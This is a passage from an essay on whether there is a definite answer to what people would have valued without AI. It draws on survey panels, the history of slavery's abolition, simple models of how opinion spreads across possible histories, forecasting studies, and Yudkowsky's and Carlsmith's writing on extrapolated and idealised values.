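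Answering the no-AI question means comparing candidate worlds for the same country, which have far more in common than Australia and Pakistan do. Pakistan has the same religion, neighbours and colonial past in all of its candidate worlds at the end of November 2022. Given the worldwide divergence, wealth alone evidently doesn't determine a country's values, which removes one reason to expect its candidate worlds to agree. But the divergence doesn't show that they disagree, since Australia and Pakistan may have moved apart for reasons that all the candidate worlds share. A forecast of a country's values based on its wealth, region and religion together might be quite accurate in most of them.

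### Changing minds and changing generations

A nation's values can change because people change their minds or because younger people with different views replace older ones. Replacement is slow and fairly predictable, so the more a value's popularity depends on it, the less thirty years of accidents can change the share of people who hold that value.

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a way to tell how often individuals really change, by asking the same people the same question three times. When someone's second answer differs from their first, the third should usually match the second if they have changed their mind, but is as likely to match the first if they are wavering around a settled view. They applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the US General Social Survey from 2006 to 2014. The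 results were complicated but fitted settled views somewhat better than lasting changes of mind. Later work, using a different method and more than 500 questions from the same survey, more strongly suggested that people form their views before adulthood.

However, three interviews over a few years can miss slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six panels that ran for much longer. It allows for both the lasting influence of a person's early years and later change, for example after a major life transition. Becoming a parent is one that could plausibly affect what somebody thinks about obedience.

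Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared the full German survey with a smaller group who had answered in both 1997 and 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the early convergence between East and West to people changing their minds and one-third to the replacement of generations. After 2002, replacement accounted for nearly all of it. On support for the unemployed, the gap between East and West shrank by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the full survey, but by only half a point among the people who answered every time. The sudden change of regime seems to have led adults to reconsider their views for a decade or so, after which they mostly kept the views they had reached.

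The slow replacement of older generations by younger ones limits how much a country's values can change by 2052, the date of the no-AI question. Given the age structure of the United States, roughly half the adults of 2052 will have turned 18 since the branch point. If views on obedience settle before adulthood, language models can change the national share who hold a given view mainly through that half. A ten-point difference between these younger adults in worlds with and without language models would then be a difference of about five points in the whole population. Many of them will also have spent most of their childhood before the branch point, which would reduce the difference further. Slow replacement limits the divergence caused by accidents in the same way as it limits the systematic effect of language models.

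Some values change faster than generational replacement allows. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s. Replacement alone is not a plausible explanation for such a fast rise, so many adults must have changed their minds. Obedience has rarely been the subject of a national campaign, and as long as that remains true, attitudes to it will probably change more slowly.

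### Could slavery have lasted?

Surveys of values go back less than a century, so studies of longer periods have to rely on historical cases. Scholars have argued most about the abolition of slavery. Slavery had existed for thousands of years when Britain, a leading slave-trading nation, banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in most British colonies, and Britain used its navy and its diplomats to press other countries to end their slave trades. By the end of the twentieth century slavery was illegal almost everywhere, and hardly anybody defended it in public.

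The philosopher William MacAskill uses this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that the values of the distant future are still open. The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* explains that he judges how much it matters to bring about an outcome by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency. By contingency he means whether, and for how long, the outcome would have occurred anyway. He argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. Elsewhere, in a remark quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he says only that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

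MacAskill's argument relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) explains why a movement against the slave trade arose in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. Many people in Britain had disapproved of slavery for decades without organising against it. In an interview with Asterisk, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the American Revolution and its aftermath created new political, moral and cultural circumstances. During the conflict, British and American writers had accused each other of hypocrisy about slavery, and afterwards taking a stand against the slave trade became a way to show virtue. A small group formed in these conditions and chose the slave trade as its cause.

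Brown also doubts that greater wealth and education would eventually have ended slavery. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, he thinks none of the arguments for the claim that they would have succeeds. If he is right, slavery could plausibly still have been widespread in 2023.

How contingent this makes the British campaign depends on when candidate worlds branch off from ours. In many that branch off in 1750, the American colonies never rebel, or rebel and lose. On Brown's account, the campaign in those worlds would probably have started later, if at all. Worlds that branch off in 1783 all contain the American victory, which he considers decisive. A campaign within the next ten or twenty years was then much more likely, though it could still have failed in Parliament.

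Brown's history is more persuasive about how the campaign began than about what would have happened without it. It describes one route to abolition in detail. As with Lebow's story about Mozart, an outcome isn't necessarily improbable just because one route to it was. A religious revival, a slave revolt or a different war might have started a campaign in 1810 or 1850.

Abolition could have depended on activism without depending on accidents. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable, and quotes MacAskill's view that thinkers, writers, politicians, formerly enslaved activists and enslaved rebels ended slavery together. That may well be true, but if nearly every candidate world would have produced such people within a few generations, abolition did not depend on any particular activist.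 To show that slavery could easily have survived, MacAskill needs the stronger claim that many candidate worlds never produce a successful movement.

### Economic interest

*Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by the historian Eric Williams, gives the classic argument that abolition was likely. In its simplest form, the argument is that industrialisation made slavery less and less profitable and that abolition ended an institution already in decline. If so, slavery should end at about the same stage of economic development in every candidate world that industrialises, though different people would lead the campaign.

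Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) badly damaged the economic explanation of abolition. Drescher argued that the British slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament voted to abolish the slave trade, so Britain acted against its own economic interest. Brown has remarked that few historians have held to the economic explanation since. The cost of emancipation is further evidence against it. In 1833 Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slaveowners, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending.

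Drescher's evidence bears more on when slavery ended than on whether it would have ended. It shows that economic decline did not force Britain to act in 1807. Slavery might still have become unprofitable by 1900 or 1950, in which case abolition would have come later in candidate worlds without a British campaign.

Later history gives some reason to doubt even this weaker version. Slaveowners in the American South were prospering on the eve of the Civil War, and some ironworks there used enslaved workers. In the twentieth century Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both industrial powers, forced millions of people to work. Industry and forced labour can evidently coexist for some time. But neither regime kept mass forced labour for more than a few decades, so these cases don't show that a modern economy could support slavery indefinitely.

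### Revolution, war and the spread of ideas

Other historians have thought that slavery was doomed for moral or political reasons, such as the spread of Enlightenment ideas about liberty. On that view, slavery would be abolished in every candidate world where those ideas spread, even if it remained profitable. The argument's weakness is that many people who held such ideas also owned slaves. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he freed very few of the hundreds of people he owned.

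*On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill for crediting abolition to moral persuasion and neglecting revolution, war and payments to buy off slaveowners. In Haiti, enslaved people rose up in 1791 and won their freedom by force. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

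This criticism adds routes to abolition that didn't depend on a committee in London, and more routes make the outcome more likely. But wars and revolts can fail, and their results can be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. If the American South had won its independence, slavery would probably have lasted longer there. Explaining abolition by political violence therefore makes its date in any particular country look more accidental, but also makes it harder to believe that slavery would have survived everywhere.

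### Whether and when

A simple calculation separates the two questions. Suppose that from 1780 on, slavery has the same chance of ending in each decade until it ends. The table shows the share of candidate worlds in which slavery would still exist at later dates, for three invented values of that chance.

| Chance of ending in each decade | Still legal in 1830 | Still legal in 1880 | Still legal in 2020 |
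|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 77 per cent | 60 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 33 per cent | 11 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Anyone who accepts the bottom row should think that the date was largely a matter of luck but slavery would almost certainly have ended by now. MacAskill's conclusion requires something like the top row. Brown's evidence that the campaign could easily have started later is compatible with all three rows.

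The historical record is of little use in choosing between the rows, because the abolitions were not independent of each other. British and American Quakers wrote to each other and shared arguments. The revolt in Haiti grew out of the upheaval of the French Revolution. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 under pressure from British warships. There were dozens of national abolitions, but they may amount to only a few separate trials for estimating a probability. The thousands of years in which no lasting abolition movement arose suggest that the chance of one arising in any decade was very low in farming societies, but they are much weaker evidence about societies with newspapers, mass petitions and elected parliaments, which had never existed before on that scale.

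The chance would not have stayed constant either. Each abolition made the next more likely, so worlds in which one great power acted early would probably have ended slavery much sooner than the rest. But slaveowners who held on to power could have used it to suppress opposition, and the chance might then have fallen over time. This entrenchment is the best reason to take the top row seriously, because without it a long delay is more plausible than slavery that never ends.

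The same distinction applies to attitudes to obedience. Imagine a country where 38 per cent of adults named obedience in 2022, and where in every candidate world the share eventually falls to 20 per cent at half a point a year. Accident determines only when the fall begins, which could be any time from 2025 to 2045. The share in 2052 could then be anywhere from 24.5 to 34.5 per cent, even though it will have reached 20 per cent in every candidate world by 2081.

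## How quickly does the range of answers widen as the horizon grows?

The delayed decline is only one way the cross-world spread can change as the horizon grows. When an accident changes some people's opinions, the change may fade, last or be copied by others, and the spread grows differently in each case. Simple models with invented numbers show how large the difference is.

In each model, the candidate worlds start with the same share of adults naming obedience, and small accidents then make the shares diverge. The standard deviation across worlds measures the spread. If the shares follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the worlds lie within one standard deviation of the average.

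### Changes that fade

Suppose that a country's schooling, prosperity and religion set a level for the share, say 30 per cent, and that opinion tends to return to it. A scandal about unruly schools might raise the share to 34 per cent one year, but most of the increase would disappear over the next decade or two. Let *s* be the size of the typical accidental push in a year, and let *c* be the strength of the pull, the fraction of any gap that closes per year. After *t* years the standard deviation across worlds is

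*s* √((1 − exp(−2*ct*)) / (2*c*)).

With yearly pushes of 2 points and a pull of 0.1, the spread is 1.9 points after one year, 4.2 after ten and 4.5 after thirty. It then stops growing, because the effects of old accidents fade as fast as new accidents add to the spread. A push loses half its effect within seven years and 95 per cent within thirty. In such a country, the accidents of the 2040s would matter much more in 2052 than those of 2023.

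The same pull would shrink a systematic effect unless its cause kept acting. If the arrival of chatbots lowered the share by five points once and changed nothing else, only a quarter of a point of that drop would remain in 2052. But almost the whole effect would be visible by then if chatbots took five points off the long-run level the share is pulled toward, for example by permanently changing where parents get advice.

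### Changes that last

Without the pull, every accidental push has a permanent effect. The share follows a random walk, and its standard deviation across worlds is *s*√*t*. With the same yearly pushes of 2 points, the spread is 6.3 points after ten years, 11 after thirty and 14.1 after fifty. Pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the horizon has to be four times as long for the spread to double. This is much slower than the exponential growth of errors in a chaotic system, but the spread keeps growing until the share gets close to 0 or 100 per cent.

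In a random walk, a single push of five points in 2022 would still make a five-point difference in 2052, but it would be hard to notice because worlds would by then typically lie 11 points from their average. A steady push becomes easier to detect over time. If language models lowered the share by 0.2 points every year, the effect would be 2 points after ten years, when the spread is 6.3 points, and 20 points after a century, when the spread is also 20.

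### Changes that attract imitators

The mathematician George Pólya studied a process in which early accidents have a permanent influence. An urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is black, the chance of drawing black next rises from a half to two-thirds. The balls could represent strict and lenient parents, with each new parent copying an existing one at random.

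The share of black balls changes less and less as the urn fills, so it eventually settles on a value that differs from urn to urn. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, and the standard deviation is 29 points. Starting from 50 of each, the standard deviation is only about 5 points, and the first draw changes the chance of black from 50 per cent to just 50.5 or 49.5.

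If ten new parents join the second urn each year, the spread is 3.5 points after ten years and 4.3 after thirty, which is close to the spread for a share with a pull. But with the pull, a world where the share is unusually high after thirty years is no more likely than any other to have a high share after a hundred, whereas in the urn the correlation between the shares at those two dates is 0.91. Someone estimating only the uncertainty in the 2052 share can ignore this difference, but it matters for whether an accident in the 2020s could have a lasting influence.

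The proportions in an urn that began with one ball for every adult in a large country would hardly vary. The model is therefore more relevant to new questions, on which a few early opinions can set the pattern, than to obedience. Even on new questions, people may not simply copy each other. In the song experiments, early leads tended to shrink because listeners also had their own tastes, a correction that Pólya's urn lacks.

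### Views that flip

The last model concerns a view with only two states. Each year, a person who names obedience has a 2 per cent chance of ceasing to do so, and a person who doesn't has a 2 per cent chance of starting. The correlation between somebody's view now and their view *t* years later is

(1 − 2 × 0.02)*ᵗ* = 0.96*ᵗ*.

This is 0.66 after ten years, 0.29 after thirty and 0.13 after fifty. After thirty years, 65 per cent of people would hold the same view as at the start, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

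These flips make individuals hard to predict, but they would hardly affect how much a national share varies across worlds. If millions of people flip independently, with equal chances in each direction, the share moves towards 50 per cent along nearly the same path in every world. If the chances are unequal, it settles at a different level. For example, if 2.8 per cent of those who name obedience stop each year and 1.2 per cent of the others start, the share approaches 30 per cent.

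The spread is much greater if a single national policy flips. Suppose a government either requires schools to teach obedience or forbids it, and has a 2 per cent chance of reversing the policy each year. After thirty years, the original policy would be in force in 65 per cent of the candidate worlds and the opposite policy in the other 35 per cent.

| Years since the branch point | Share with a pull | Random walk | Urn starting from 50 and 50 | Correlation of a flipping view with its start |
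|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 0.96 |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 0.66 |
| 30 | 4.5 points | 11.0 points | 4.3 points | 0.29 |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 14.1 points | 4.5 points | 0.13 |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 20.0 points | 4.7 points | 0.02 |

### Which model fits real opinion?

In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) constructed 66 series tracking American public opinion on particular policies. They used them to test the "thermostatic" model, in which the public reacts against the direction of government policy, wanting less spending after the government spends more, and vice versa. The model worked on issues where the two parties regularly took opposing positions, but failed on issues that don't divide the parties and on issues where opinion had changed in a lasting way.

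In a later book, *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) proposed that three models are enough to describe how opinion moves. On some issues, they say, opinion rises and falls around a stable average and after fifty years is roughly where it started. This resembles the share with a pull. On issues of "cultural shift", opinion instead follows a long trend as society's values change.

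The changes in attitudes to obedience in Australia and Pakistan look more like long trends than movements around a fixed level, but such trends need not be random walks. If rising education steadily lowers the share in every candidate world, the share can change a great deal over time while differing little between worlds. In that case, the share could be pulled towards a level that is itself moving.

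The best-fitting model can also depend on how often opinion is polled. In a poll of a thousand people with a true share of 30 per cent, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The difference between two such polls therefore has a standard deviation of about 2 points even if nobody changes their mind, which is as large as the yearly pushes in the models. An unusually high result also tends to be followed by a lower one, as it would be if there were a pull. Frequent polls can therefore appear to return to a stable level while the underlying opinion wanders.

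Short records make the spread over decades hard to estimate. A pull of 0.02 a year takes 35 years to halve a deviation, so it would be hard to distinguish from no pull in forty years of surveys. This matters only moderately for the no-AI question, because the spread after thirty years would be 8.4 points with the weak pull and 11 with none. After a hundred years, the spread would be 9.9 points with the weak pull and 20 with none.

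Interviews with the same people can test the flipping model. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, presents the three-interview test described earlier as an equation:

expected third answer = *α* + *β*[*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer].

Here *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and *φ* is the weight on the second answer. *φ* should be 1 in the flipping model if people report their views accurately, and 0.5 if they only waver around a settled view.

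The difference between real flips and wavering is large over long horizons. Suppose answers given two years apart have a correlation of 0.6. Over ten years, the correlation falls to 0.08 if the changes are real flips but stays at 0.6 if they are only wavering. Kiley and Vaisey found that most evidence leaned towards settled views, so a flipping model fitted to two interviews close together in time would probably make adults' opinions look far too changeable.

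However, a survey record comes from only one history, so it cannot directly measure the spread across candidate worlds. Some of what moved opinion in that history would also have happened in the other worlds. For example, anyone reaching 80 in 2052 was already 50 at the branch point, so much of the effect of ageing is the same in every candidate world. Treating every past change as an accident would therefore exaggerate the spread, though a record from an unusually calm period could make it look too small.

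### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Forecasts provide some indirect evidence, because nobody can reliably predict an outcome that depends on future accidents. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments about distant forecasts rely on a few famous successes or failures. A properly designed test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years.

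For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts, mostly about events one to five years away. The experts' forecasts were better than random guesses, and in a later article Tetlock and three co-authors reject the common summary that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But on changes of leader, government policy and the economy, the experts found it hard to beat well-informed people from other fields, or simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

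The later article, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023), scored forecasts from a small side project. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

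Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. They also scored a benchmark in which the forecast for every case on the list was the actual frequency of such events over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

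| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: benchmark | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9 per cent to the rest. On borders, specialists were no better than the others. Their error was about a third lower than the benchmark's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25.

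The scores rise partly because the questions get harder, and not only because forecasters lose foresight. Few countries change their nuclear status in five years, so a forecaster who predicts "no change" for every country is nearly always right. More countries change status in 25 years, which makes even a well-informed forecast harder and raises the benchmark's own score.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that people underestimated how much risk accumulates over time. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of an event in each five-year period should give it a 41 per cent chance over 25 years, by the same kind of multiplication as in Lebow's story about Mozart. Most of those who started from 10 per cent or more raised their estimates by less than this calculation requires. If people who imagine alternative histories make the same mistake, they will tend to think a distant outcome is more settled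 than their own short-range judgements imply.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale had steps of ten points, so 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose things that change slowly. They didn't ask who would be the American president in 25 years because they considered it far-fetched that anyone could predict that.

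They then checked whether the results depended on chance events that had nearly turned out differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly greater. But if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have done worse than the others on that question, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.73, because they had thought such a war less likely.

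Nobody knows how probable that war was. Tetlock and colleagues note that the yearly risk may have been 5 per cent or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 per cent, the chance of getting through 25 years without such a war would have been 28 per cent.

### Forecasting a year of social change

None of those questions was about values. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) examined topics closer to values. The Collaborative, a network of researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, invited social scientists to predict twelve monthly American data series on life satisfaction, emotion on social media, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias.

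Each team received 39 months of past data. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams received more recent data and submitted 546 forecasts for the last six months of that period. The organisers compared the forecasts with three simple methods: repeating the historical average, assuming a random walk and extending a straight line. For the first tournament, they also asked 802 members of the public for their predictions.

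In the first tournament, the social scientists beat all three simple methods on only one of the twelve series and were no better than the public on eight. In the second, they beat all three methods on five series. Teams that used past data did better than those relying only on theory or intuition, and simpler statistical models did better than complicated ones.

The forecasts in the first tournament were worse for the first six months than for the last six. The Forecasting Collaborative divided each forecast's error by the typical error of a one-month random-walk forecast on the earlier data. This scaled error was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. Many series had jumped when the pandemic began and later moved back towards their old levels, as a share with a pull does after a large shock, so a forecast that stayed near the old level became more accurate with time.

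Not every change followed that pattern. The researchers tentatively suggest that a police officer's killing of George Floyd in May 2020 changed attitudes towards African Americans just after the first forecasts were due. If so, those attitudes depended for a time on a single encounter that could easily have gone differently. The tournament was too short to show whether any such effect would last thirty years.

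### Have AI forecasters changed the picture?

AI systems have become much better at forecasting, but the results so far are for very short horizons. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

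The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The firm Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions.

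People and AI systems may not be using independent methods, so reaching the same accuracy might not mean that both are near the limit of what anybody could predict. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. If an AI system largely repeats the judgement of human traders, its agreement with people is weak evidence about the limit.

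Success on short-range forecasting questions can't show how determinate a country's values are over thirty years. According to Metaculus, every question in the spring 2026 tournament would be settled between January and May, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it enters. In principle, researchers could train a language model only on texts written before 1995 and score its thirty-year forecasts today, but they would have to keep out every later text that might reveal the answers.

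### Why success proves more than failure

Suppose that, when somebody makes a forecast, the event has a chance *p* of happening. Here *p* can stand for the proportion of candidate worlds in which it happens, if those worlds are equally probable. A forecaster who gives the event a probability *f* will have an expected Brier score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first part comes from differences among the candidate worlds in whether the event happens. It is zero if the event happens in all of them or in none, and 0.25 if it happens in half of them. Knowledge about the present cannot remove it. The second part comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the chance of the event, and better knowledge can reduce this part to zero.

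A poor score doesn't show whether the forecaster was ignorant of a settled answer or the outcome was still undetermined. A forecaster who says 50 per cent about the questionnaires that burned in 2022 will score 0.25, even though the answers already existed. The same forecast about a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed gets the same score because the outcome is indeterminate. The social scientists' failures in 2020 may therefore mean that opinion depended on unpredictable events, or only that the scientists had inadequate theories and data.

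A good score is more informative because neither part can be negative. The nuclear specialists' average of 0.05 at 25 years suggests that *p*(1 − *p*) was no more than about 0.05 on average. If all the cases were equally uncertain, at least 95 per cent of the candidate worlds would have agreed on each one. The same score could arise if a fifth of the cases were evenly balanced and the rest were settled. For borders, the score of 0.15 implies agreement in at least 82 per cent of the worlds, again assuming equal uncertainty across cases.

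These limits apply to expected scores, so a lucky forecaster can exceed them. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within weeks, so the study contains fewer independent pieces of evidence than forecasts. Still, the study is evidence about a world without chatbots, since nearly all of the period from 1988 to 2022 came before ChatGPT.

Tetlock and colleagues also chose their questions to test forecasting skill, not determinacy. They left out countries such as Iceland because anyone could have predicted that those countries would not build nuclear weapons. Easy predictions like these don't prove expertise, but they show that some outcomes were almost certain 25 years ahead. A random sample of questions about the future would contain many more easy questions, along with many as hard to answer as who will be president in the distant future.

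### Grain against horizon

The final table combines the models and the forecasting records. Its first four rows describe an invented country like A, where 38 per cent of adults named obedience in 2022. Across its no-AI worlds, the average share falls by 0.3 points a year to 29 per cent in 2052 and then stays there. Each entry is the percentage of candidate worlds that would agree on the answer. Where an entry is a range, one end comes from the random walk and the other from the model in which the share has a pull of 0.1.

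"Measured" means that repeated surveys or scored forecasts support the entry, since nobody can survey the candidate worlds. For example, even the rapid rise in American support for same-sex marriage averaged less than two points a year, so an accident is very unlikely to shift support by ten points within one year. "Modelled" entries depend on the invented pushes and pulls. The hundred-year entries are conjectures, because they also assume that the same process continues for the whole century. The last two rows use the specialists' Brier scores and treat all the cases on each list as equally uncertain.

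| Question | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the share, to the nearest point? | 20–21 (modelled) | 6–10 (modelled) | 4–9 (modelled) | 2–9 (conjectured) |
| Is the share within ten points of the average? | Nearly 100 (measured) | 89–98 (modelled) | 64–97 (modelled) | 38–97 (conjectured) |
| Do most adults leave obedience out? | Nearly 100 (measured) | 99 or more (modelled) | 97 or more (modelled) | 85 or more (conjectured) |
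| Is the share lower than in 2022? | 56 (modelled) | 68–76 (modelled) | 79–98 (modelled) | 67–98 (conjectured) |
| Has a given country on the list declared itself a nuclear power? | 98 or more (measured over 5 years) | 97 or more (measured) | 95 or more (measured over 25 years) | Above 50 (conjectured) |
| Has a given border on the list changed? | 94 or more (measured over 5 years) | 92 or more (measured) | 82 or more (measured over 25 years) | Possibly near 50 (conjectured) |

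## If there is only a range of answers, can it still serve as a baseline?

If long-range counterfactuals lose their answers, it may seem that nobody can judge what AI has done to people's values. The argument has two premises:

1. To judge how AI has influenced people's values, one needs a fact about what they would have valued without it.
2. Over several decades, there is no such fact.

If both are true, no amount of evidence will ever allow a judgement about 2052.

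Whether there is such a fact depends on how precise the answer must be. Fewer than one in ten of the modelled no-AI worlds for country A had the same share of adults naming obedience in 2052, to the nearest percentage point, but in at least 97 per cent of them most adults left obedience out. An average over the no-AI worlds, or the chance of some outcome in them, may also have a definite value even when no single history does. The second premise is therefore true of exact figures but false of many less precise facts.

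The first premise is plausible only if the coarser facts count. Epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths smoking caused in a country without knowing which smokers would otherwise have lived. Even knowing a single alternative history in full wouldn't be enough, because accidents can make AI appear to have lowered a share that it tends to raise. So the argument works only if "fact" means something coarse in one premise and something exact in the other. How to use a range is still a practical problem.

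### Judging only where the histories agree

The most cautious approach is to judge only outcomes that are the same in nearly all the candidate worlds. Suppose a majority in country A names obedience in 2052. At most 3 per cent of the modelled no-AI worlds have such a majority, so this result would be unlikely if language models had made no difference.

This approach leaves a great deal unjudged. If the no-AI average is 29 per cent and the actual share is 45, obedience has gained 16 points. But most adults still leave it out, as they do in nearly every no-AI world, so anyone who judged only by the majority would see no influence.

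The questions also have to be fixed in advance. Suppose somebody checks twenty unrelated outcomes, on each of which 97 per cent of the candidate worlds agree. Even if AI has changed nothing, the chance that at least one outcome goes against the consensus is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. A critic of AI who searched through enough surveys would usually find such an outcome.

Requiring complete agreement can also rule out nearly everything. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues that lets an AI system follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. They object that in practice the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

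An older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), treats disagreement as a matter of degree. It suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. Yudkowsky recognised that this extrapolation might not give one answer, and defined three quantities to describe how it could go wrong.

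| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | "cases where your extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable, or random" | You have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | Self-contradiction, inconsistency and situations where you would object either way | You wouldn't want a banana if you got one, but would complain if you didn't |
| Distance | "how difficult it would be to explain your volition to your current self", and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were | At a short distance you would readily agree, and at a long one you would find the result incomprehensible |

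Yudkowsky's "spread" is broader than the cross-world spread, because the 30 per cent chance may come from quantum randomness, from facts that are settled but unknown, or from a calculation too long to carry out. Only quantum randomness would leave the question without an answer once the starting state was fully specified.

Where spread is significant, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. If spread and muddle together grew too large, the AI should set the problem aside and call a programmer,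 or shut down, rather than guess.

The same asymmetry works for a range of histories. If almost no history without language models leads to 70 per cent of adults naming obedience, that is some reason to be wary of a chatbot that pushes a country there, but it doesn't justify pushing the country towards the no-AI average of 29 per cent, since few of those histories end at exactly that figure. Yudkowsky called the three quantities ad hoc, and by the end of the essay he no longer thought the AI's initial design had to include the rules about influence.

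### Diverging selves and diverging histories

Extrapolating what people would want on reflection has its own indeterminacy, which is easy to confuse with the indeterminacy of history. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. He doubts that each person has only one such version. Reading a certain novel before a certain experience, rather than after it, may lead someone to very different values, even if they would eventually learn everything there is to know either way.

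Carlsmith points out that if each person chose how to be idealised, the choice might depend on the weather, what they had for breakfast or which books they had read. If we then asked which choice best represented the person's real wishes, the answer might depend on the same things.

Small things like breakfast and the weather make histories diverge, as they do idealisations, but that is the only similarity. A no-AI history includes everything that would have happened to people, such as advertising, grief, bad arguments and early death. By 2052 it also includes people who were never born in our history. An idealised self starts from one actual person and leaves out whatever we count as a distortion. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. We need to know how many people would read it to predict a no-AI history, but idealising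 a person requires us to decide whether reading it would be an insight or a kind of brainwashing, which facts about sales can't settle.

For the same reason, we have a natural way to weight alternative histories but not alternative selves. If objective chances exist, some no-AI histories were more probable than others in November 2022. There is no corresponding chance that an ideal process of reflection would begin with reading the Stoics rather than reading novels, so anyone assigning weights would have to judge which kinds of reflection are better. A baseline defined as what people would have valued on reflection, had there been no AI, would be indeterminate about both the history and the process of reflection.

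Carlsmith allows that idealisation may still be useful. Few of a person's possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and limited agreement of this kind may be enough to act on. Similarly, a historical baseline might still be usable if we make judgements only where nearly all the possible histories agree.

### Measuring a shift against the spread

To use more of the range, one can compare the actual share with the whole distribution of no-AI shares. Suppose the actual share in 2052 is 10 points above the no-AI average. The table shows what follows if the standard deviation across worlds is 4 points, roughly what the model with a pull gave after fifty years, or 14 points, roughly what the random walk gave. The table assumes a bell curve and the same spread with and without AI.

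| | Spread of 4 points | Spread of 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that accidents alone produce a gap of at least 10 points, in either direction | 1 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Smallest gap that accidents would produce less than 5 per cent of the time | 8 points | 27 points |
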